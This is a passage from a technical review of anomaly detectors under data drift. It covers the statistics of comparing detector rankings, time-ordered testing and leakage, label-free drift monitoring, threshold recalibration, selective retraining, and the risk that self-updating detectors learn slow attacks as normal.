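With only five detectors, a correlation of 0.6 cannot be distinguished from chance, though it looks like moderate support for the noise test. If the two rankings were unrelated, all 120 possible orders on the later data would be equally likely, and 21 of them (17.5%) would give a correlation of 0.6 or more. The probability rises to 35% if equally strong negative correlations count too. Even if the rankings differed only by a single swap between neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9, the two-sided p-value would be 8.3%. Only perfect agreement would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and with four models, as in Zaro's study, even that would not pass.

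The ranks also don't show how far apart the detectors are. If C, D and E have false-alarm rates of 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% on the later data, and each rate has a sampling error of 0.2 percentage points, their order is mostly due to chance.

### What an adequate study would need

An observed rank correlation of 0.6 is significant at the 5% level with 12 detectors, but a study needs about 20 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. An approximate 95% confidence interval is tanh(artanh(r_s) ± 2.02/√(n − 3)), where r_s is the observed rank correlation and n is the number of detectors. If r_s is 0.6, the interval is 0.20 to 0.83 with 20 detectors and 0.38 to 0.76 with 50. Twenty versions of the same autoencoder would not count as 20 detectors, because they share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

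The number of separate drifts matters as much. Testing twenty detectors on one changed dataset gives a precise correlation for that change, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlation can vary greatly from one change to another. If the true correlation varied between drifts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over nine drifts would have a standard error of 0.1 however many detectors were tested. *AnoShift* could supply some of the later data, but its large break in 2014 counts as only one drift.

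Each detector would need a clean score, a noise score and a score on later data, all at the same frozen threshold. The researchers should correlate false-alarm rates and recall separately, since the results for the two differed on Zaro's later traffic. They should also avoid ranking detectors by the share of their clean score they keep under noise. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a simple linear model that kept 101% of its score under noise. Its clean score was only 0.55, close to chance, so noise could not lower it much.

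Random variation in detectors' scores would make a noise test look less predictive than it is, because it weakens the correlation between scores on the test and scores under real drift, just as added noise weakens the correlation between features. If real differences between detectors account for 70% of the variance in one set of scores and 80% in the other, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.6. Training each detector several times and testing on many labelled anomalies would reduce this effect.

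The researchers would have to fix the types and levels of noise before looking at the later data. If they tried 15 unrelated noise settings and kept the best, they would have a 54% chance of finding at least one significant correlation even if no setting had predictive value. The study should include detectors trained with noise, but as a separate group.

Finally, the researchers should compare the noise test with easier and more specific alternatives. They could also rank the same detectors by clean score and by performance under a simulated mean shift, then compare how well each ranking predicts the later results. If false-alarm rates under noise had a correlation of 0.6 with later false-alarm rates, and both had a correlation of 0.7 with the clean rate, the correlation between them would fall to about 0.22 after accounting for the clean rate. Detecting a correlation that small with 80%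 probability would take about 160 detectors, far more than any of the anomaly detector studies above included.

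## Testing on later data and monitoring in use

A time-ordered test exposes a detector to real drift, unlike the simulations above. Once the detector is in service, the operator has to notice further changes without timely labels and decide how to respond.

### How to run a time-ordered test

Suppose the developers of the office network monitor have labelled traffic from January to December. They could test the monitor as follows:

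1. Choose a cut-off date, such as the end of March, and train only on earlier records.
2. Calculate the scaling constants, the choice of features and the replacements for missing values from those records alone.
3. Set the threshold on the last two weeks of March, which they keep out of the model's training.
4. Freeze the whole system and run it on all traffic from April to December, with attacks at their natural rate.
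5. Report the false-alarm rate, recall, precision and number of attacks for each month separately.
6. Repeat with later cut-off dates, to see how much the results depend on the starting point.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for tests on later data. They studied Android malware classifiers, which had published F1 scores of up to 0.99, and argued that unrealistic experiments had inflated the results. First, every training record must be older than every test record. Second, the harmless and malicious records in each test period must come from the same time. Third, the share of malware in the test set must match the share expected in use.

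The rule that harmless and malicious records should come from the same period is the easiest to overlook. If the normal traffic in a test comes from March and the attacks come from June, a detector can score well by recognising a software update that the company installed in May. Every attack record shows the update and no normal record does, so the detector can separate the two groups by date without recognising any sign of an attack.

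Several other leaks make results look better than they would be in service.

| Leak | Why it flatters the detector |
|---|---|
| Random split of the records | The training data contain examples of the later behaviour |
| Scaling constants from the whole dataset | The scaling already allows for part of the drift |
| Threshold chosen on the test period | The threshold compensates for part of the drift |
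| Overlapping windows at the cut-off date | Some readings appear in both training and test data |
| Labels confirmed after the cut-off date | The model learns from facts that nobody knew at the time |

The scaling leak can have a large effect. In the earlier example, the average rose from 200 to 260 connections a minute, so a typical later minute had a standardised value of 1.5. If the developers calculate the constants from equal amounts of old and new data, the mean is 230, the standard deviation is 50, and that value falls to 0.6.

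Late labels are a problem mainly for classifiers and for thresholds that developers tune on known anomalies. If customers take up to 60 days to report fraud, a bank that trains a model at the end of March has incomplete labels for February and March. A fair test has to use the labels the bank had on that date, not the corrected ones in the archive.

To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under the curve of a measure f over N test periods:

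AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_k (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

AUT is convenient for comparing models but can hide a sharp drop in recall late in the test period. A detector with 80% recall in each of four months has an AUT of 0.8, and so does one with 90% recall in the first three months and 30% in the fourth, although only the second needs urgent attention.

Monthly results also have wider margins of error than a single result for the whole test period. With 20 attacks in a month and a recall of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a drop from 85% to 70% between two months could easily be due to chance. Longer periods reduce this error but make it harder to tell when a change happened.

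### Changes that have not happened yet

A time-ordered test covers only the drifts in the archive, which may be very few. In *AnoShift*, a test of BERT that ended in 2013 would have covered three good years and shown no sign of the collapse in 2014. If a major break has probability p each year, independently of other years, the probability of three years without one is (1 − p)³. This is still 5% when p is 63%, so three years without a break are weak evidence that breaks are rare.

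Archived attacks come from people who had not yet encountered the new detector. Once it is in service, attackers can change their methods in response to its alarms. A simulation, such as one with a causal model, can cover changes that have not happened, but only the ones its designer thinks of.

### Monitoring inputs, scores and delayed labels

Changes in the inputs are usually the first sign of drift that an operator can measure. A drift monitor might use the population stability index to compare each feature's distribution this week with its distribution in the training data. This shows which features changed, but not whether the change harms detection.

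Monitoring the anomaly scores gives a signal more closely tied to the detector's decisions. Han and colleagues first convert each score into its rank among the scores of normal training data, which makes differences visible where scores are crowded together. They then divide the ranks into bins and measure the divergence between the old and new histograms. To test whether the divergence is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the old and new records together and recalculate it. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the original.

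A test of the whole score distribution can miss a change that matters to analysts, because only scores in the distribution's tail trigger alarms. On device A in the power-grid trial, false alarms rose more than fivefold, but the test gave a p-value of 0.257. An operator should therefore also track the number of alarms.

Frequent checks make false drift alarms more likely. Even if nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends sequential tests as a future remedy. Such a test keeps a non-negative running measure of evidence for a change, which starts at 1 and does not tend to grow while the data stay the same. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An operator who raises an alarm only when the measure reaches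 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

Delayed labels are the only direct evidence of recall and the false-alarm rate, but the labels that arrive first may not represent those that arrive later. Customers notice some kinds of fraud within days and others only after months. If they start reporting fraud faster, the apparent fraud rate among recent transactions rises even though the final rate may be the same.

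To find missed anomalies, analysts also need to check some inputs that raised no alarm. Random checks are inefficient. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector misses 20% of attacks, a sample of 1,000 unflagged inputs contains on average 0.2 missed attacks. Analysts find more misses by checking more of the inputs just below the alarm threshold, but they still need a smaller random sample of the rest and need to weight the results by how heavily they sampled each group. A security team can also stage harmless imitations of attacks and count how many raise an alarm.

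### Three kinds of drift in fraud data

The fraud experiment in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* shows what monitoring without labels can and cannot detect. Its dataset has 590,540 online transactions from 182 days. The experiment trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, on the first 30 days and split most of the rest into five 30-day monitoring windows. The model's F1 was only 0.133.

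The monitoring system tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 features and the model's uncertainty. It combined these signals with information about the available labels in a score between 0 and 1:

S = A(0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P).

C is the share of decisions with a confirmed outcome. F is e^(−0.02t), where t is the age in days of the latest confirmed labels. R is the model's estimated reliability, and P measures how closely the current data resemble the original data. The factor A reduces the total when C or R is too low.

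The experiment compared the original data with three artificial drifts:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise on three features, including the transaction amount, rose from 0.3 to 2 standard deviations over the five windows. The labels stayed the same.
- **Noise and labels:** weaker noise, from 0.2 to 1.5 standard deviations, accompanied a growing share of changed labels.
- **Labels only:** a growing share of frauds took the label "legitimate", while the features stayed the same.

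A drift counted as detected in a window if S was more than 0.05 below its value for the original data in that window. The table also shows how often S fell below 0.5, the limit for insufficient evidence.

| Added drift | Windows with drift detected | Windows with S below 0.5 | S in the last window | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Noise | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.123 |
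| Noise and labels | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Labels only | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The monitors reacted most strongly to the noise, although it reduced F1 the least. Changing the labels reduced F1 the most, but the monitors did not react because the inputs, and therefore the scores, stayed the same.

The 100% detection rate for noise overstates how well the system would work in use, because an operator has no undisturbed copy of the same month for comparison. With the fixed limit of 0.5, the system would also have raised a warning in the last two windows of the original data, because the labels were getting older and less complete. From the warning alone, an operator could not have known whether a low value of S came from drift or only from the delay.

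The individual signals are more informative, and at least here, the model's scores were a better guide to harm than its inputs. The feature monitor gave its worst possible reading in all five noisy windows, so it could not distinguish 0.3 standard deviations of noise from 2. The score monitor's reading hardly changed in the first window, where F1 was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without. Its reading was much worse by the last window, when the noise was harming detection somewhat.

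The collapse of F1 in the label test gives little evidence of how a model would cope with a new kind of fraud. Relabelling cut the recorded fraud rate in the last window from 3.4% to 0.2%. If the model's recall stayed the same, this alone would reduce F1 from 0.142 to about 0.01.

The description of the mixed test also conflicts with its results. According to the description, the label changes affected between 3% and 30% of transactions, but the fraud rate in the last window fell from 3.4% to 1.0%. If all the changes were from fraud to non-fraud, about 70% of the frauds lost their label.

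### Recalibrating the threshold

The quickest response to drift is to keep the model and move its threshold. The operator collects recent inputs that are probably normal, scores them and sets the threshold to give the intended false-alarm rate. This needs no attack labels, but it restores recall only if the anomalies' scores have moved along with the normal inputs' scores.

In the earlier worked example, the threshold was 3.09. If all scores rise by 1, raising the threshold to 4.09 restores both the false-alarm rate and the recall. If only normal scores rise by 1, the same change restores the false-alarm rate but reduces recall from 82% to 46%.

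Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested recalibration on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. Their detector learns how 51 sensors and actuators normally depend on one another, and its score s_t measures how badly it reconstructs the readings at time t. Instead of applying a threshold to the score itself, they used the rise since the previous ten-second step:

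c_t = max(0, s_t − s_{t−1}).

The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of c_t on normal data held out of training. At one reading every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm every three hours. Slow changes in the score do not trigger alarms under this rule, and a long attack may trigger only one, when it begins.

On the 2015 attack data, the rule based on sudden rises raised alarms during 20 of the 41 attacks, though only 15 of those alarms pointed to the right component. A threshold chosen for the best F1 detected 15 attacks, yet its F1 was 0.77 and the rule's was 0.03. The rule scored low because F1 counted every later moment of an attack without an alarm as a miss. Long attacks therefore count for more in F1, and one supplied more than 40% of all attack readings. Koistinen and colleagues warn against judging such a detector by F1 alone, and a count of detected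 attacks is more useful here.

The model trained on 2015 data had a false-alarm rate of about 1% on normal data from 2017, or three to four false alarms an hour. Many came from the same few sensors. Recalibrating the threshold on the 2017 data lowered the false-alarm rate, which stayed low on the 2019 data. However, the detector no longer caught attacks effectively in 2019. A new model trained on the 2017 data had the same problem.

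Koistinen and colleagues take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed. That is possible, but the 2019 data are too limited to establish it, with only two four-hour recordings containing six attacks in July and five in December. The attacks may also have been harder to detect than those of 2015.

A version of the detector that used network traffic caught 22 of the 41 attacks in 2015 and, after recalibration or retraining, two of six in 2019. Six attacks are too few to show that recall fell, because a detector that still caught 54% of attacks would catch two or fewer out of six in about 28% of such tests. The evidence that the false-alarm rate held is much stronger, but that rate does not measure recall. An operator who recalibrates a threshold therefore needs to check separately whether the detector still catches attacks.

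### Retraining and selective updates

Retraining can teach the model new normal behaviour, but someone first has to establish which new records are normal. Labelling them can cost more than the computing. A model retrained only on recent data may also forget older patterns that are still normal, such as a monthly backup.

Han and colleagues designed a method called OWAD to reduce both problems. When the score test detects a shift, OWAD searches for a small set of new records that, combined with the old records that are still relevant, reproduces the new distribution of scores. Analysts check these new records and remove any anomalies. The model then learns from the rest by minimising

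L' = L + λ Σ_i Ω_i(θ'_i − θ_i)²,

where L is the usual training loss, θ_i and θ'_i are the old and new values of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ω_i is large for parameters that matter to old behaviour that is still normal, so the update changes those parameters less.

The table compares this method with no update and with ordinary retraining on the labelled supercomputer log. Both methods updated the model once, in the first period, using labels for at most 30% of the new records. For ordinary retraining, the researchers chose records with scores near the threshold.

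| Method | False alarms, period 1 | False alarms, period 3 | Missed anomalies, period 1 | Missed anomalies, period 3 | F1, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 6,585 | 135 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary retraining | 2,238 | 6,213 | 233 | 28 | 0.43 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 2,519 | 120 | 35 | 0.65 |

Ordinary retraining hardly helped here, probably because records near the threshold represented the new behaviour poorly. The results for the first period make both updated models look better than they are, because the researchers randomly split that period's data between updating and testing. The third period gives a fairer comparison because it came later.

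On login records from a large internal network, retraining on fully labelled data sometimes performed slightly better than OWAD, but it needed dozens of times as many labels.

In the power-grid trial, the researchers updated the detectors for devices B and C in week 9 and tested them in week 18. The updated detectors raised 154 false alarms on device B, compared with 1,678 without the update, and 98 on device C, compared with 3,103. This is strong evidence that a single update can remain useful for two months. The false-alarm counts don't show whether the updated detectors missed more anomalies.

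More recent training data did not always give better results. On the supercomputer log, OWAD had an F1 of about 0.65 in the third period when it was updated in the first period, but less than 0.45 when it was updated in the second. Han and colleagues suggest that a larger accumulated shift is harder to correct. The second period may also have been less like the third than the first was. An operator should therefore test an updated model on stored data from several periods before replacing the old one.

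### Learning an attack as normal

Some detectors update their model of normal behaviour during use, which researchers call test-time adaptation. They learn from each new input as it arrives, usually without a person checking it. This avoids the delay and cost of labelling, but an attack can then become part of the training data.

Suppose the office network monitor keeps a running average of a device's traffic and raises an alarm when traffic is more than three standard deviations above it. Every hour, the average moves 5% of the way towards the latest reading. An intruder starts copying files, and traffic suddenly rises by four standard deviations. Ignoring random variation, the alarm stops after six hours because the average has moved up, although the intruder is still copying files.

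A common safeguard is to learn only from inputs that the detector classifies as normal. MemStream, one of the detectors in *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*, keeps a fixed number of examples in memory and adds a new one only if it looks normal enough. In the office example, this rule would keep the sudden attack out of the average. It would also keep out a harmless jump of the same size, such as one caused by a new backup system, and the false alarms would continue until somebody intervened.

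The safeguard does not stop a patient attacker either. If the intruder raises traffic by 0.1 standard deviations an hour, the average follows two standard deviations behind and the detector never raises an alarm. After a week, traffic is almost 17 standard deviations above its original level. A frozen detector would have raised an alarm after about 30 hours.

Recalibration carries the same risk, because undetected attacks in the recent data can raise the threshold. Suppose an operator sets a new threshold at the 99.9th percentile of all recent scores, and 0.5% of the recent inputs belong to an undetected attack. If later inputs have the same mix and scores, only the top 0.1% can raise an alarm, so at least four fifths of the attack inputs stay below the threshold, even if they all score higher than the normal inputs.

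*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that when labels arrive late, corrupted data can enter a retraining set before anyone discovers the problem. OWAD's human check reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because analysts may not recognise a new attack. An operator can also wait until most labels have arrived before updating the model, keep earlier versions, and run a frozen copy beside the updated one. If their outputs start to differ, an analyst should find out why before the update continues.

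### Fixed and updating detectors compared

The largest comparison of fixed and updating detectors comes from StrAD, the benchmark in *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*. It covers 19 "online" methods, which stay fixed after training, and 10 "streaming" methods, which keep updating. All start with the same initial segment of each series and then score the later readings in order.

To study drift separately, the researchers selected a group of real series called TSB-drift from their 200 multivariate series:

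1. They divided each series into batches as long as its training segment.
2. For every feature, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each pair of batches.
3. For each pair of batches, they kept the largest divergence among the features.
4. They ranked the series by their highest divergence, then by their average divergence, and kept the top 75. (The paper's counts for individual datasets add up to only 73.)

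For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. JSD is zero for identical distributions. Its maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with logarithms to base 2. The selected series had a maximum of at least 0.65 in at least one feature, so the group contains only very large changes. The selection method, as the researchers describe it, does not remove anomalies from the batches, so a long anomaly could also count as drift.

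The researchers tested the method on artificial series. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.4 produced a divergence of only about 0.3, well below 0.65, while every artificial drift in the mean produced a divergence above 0.65. They conclude that the method separates real concept drift from a simple rise in noise.

The check is useful, but it used drifts far larger than its noise. One was a sudden jump of 2.5, or 25 times the original standard deviation. A jump of two standard deviations in a normal distribution would give a divergence of at most 0.49, so the cut-off would reject this drift along with the noise. Enough added noise would pass the cut-off. The cut-off therefore separates very large changes from smaller ones, whatever their type.

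Raising a standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 with independent noise requires ε = √(4² − 1) ≈ 3.9. Ordinary noise tests, with ε between 0.05 and 0.25, therefore change each feature's distribution far less than drift did in these real series.

The fixed detectors were more accurate overall. The researchers repeated the comparison with shorter training segments on 142 series that had enough initial data. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve.

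| Share of the training segment used | Fixed detectors | Updating detectors | Relative lead of fixed detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

Only one updating detector ranked in the top half of all methods, and seven were among the bottom ten. Compared with their results on the other series, most updating detectors lost less performance on TSB-drift than most fixed ones did. Fixed detectors still scored best on TSB-drift, but by a much smaller margin. The four best methods of each kind performed almost equally on sudden changes, periodic changes and irregular wandering, but the fixed detectors kept about half of their usual lead on slow, continuous drift. The researchers suggest that the fixed detectors had learned the shape of the signal rather than its absolute level.

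The smaller losses are only moderate evidence that updating protects against drift. The series with and without drift come largely from different systems, with different kinds of anomaly and different anomaly rates, and the anomaly rate directly affects the area under the precision-recall curve. Also, if a detector starts with a low score, its score cannot fall as far.

The fixed detectors' overall lead does not show that updating is harmful either. Most of the updating methods are designed to detect isolated unusual points, while many of the fixed ones are neural networks that can detect an unusual sequence. The researchers found no significant difference among the eight best methods on series that contained only isolated anomalies. The precision-recall area also combines all thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms a frozen threshold would produce after drift, and updating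 might help most by reducing those.

A fairer test would run the same detector with and without updates, as Han and colleagues did with DeepLog. Their updates greatly reduced false alarms, but analysts had checked the new data first. StrAD's detectors updated themselves without labels, so the two results are compatible. Speed may also be decisive for some operators. The slowest of StrAD's most efficient methods was a fixed neural network, which had the highest accuracy and scored an average of 770 readings a second. The researchers consider this fast enough for heart recordings and some machine vibration, but far too slow for high-speed network links.
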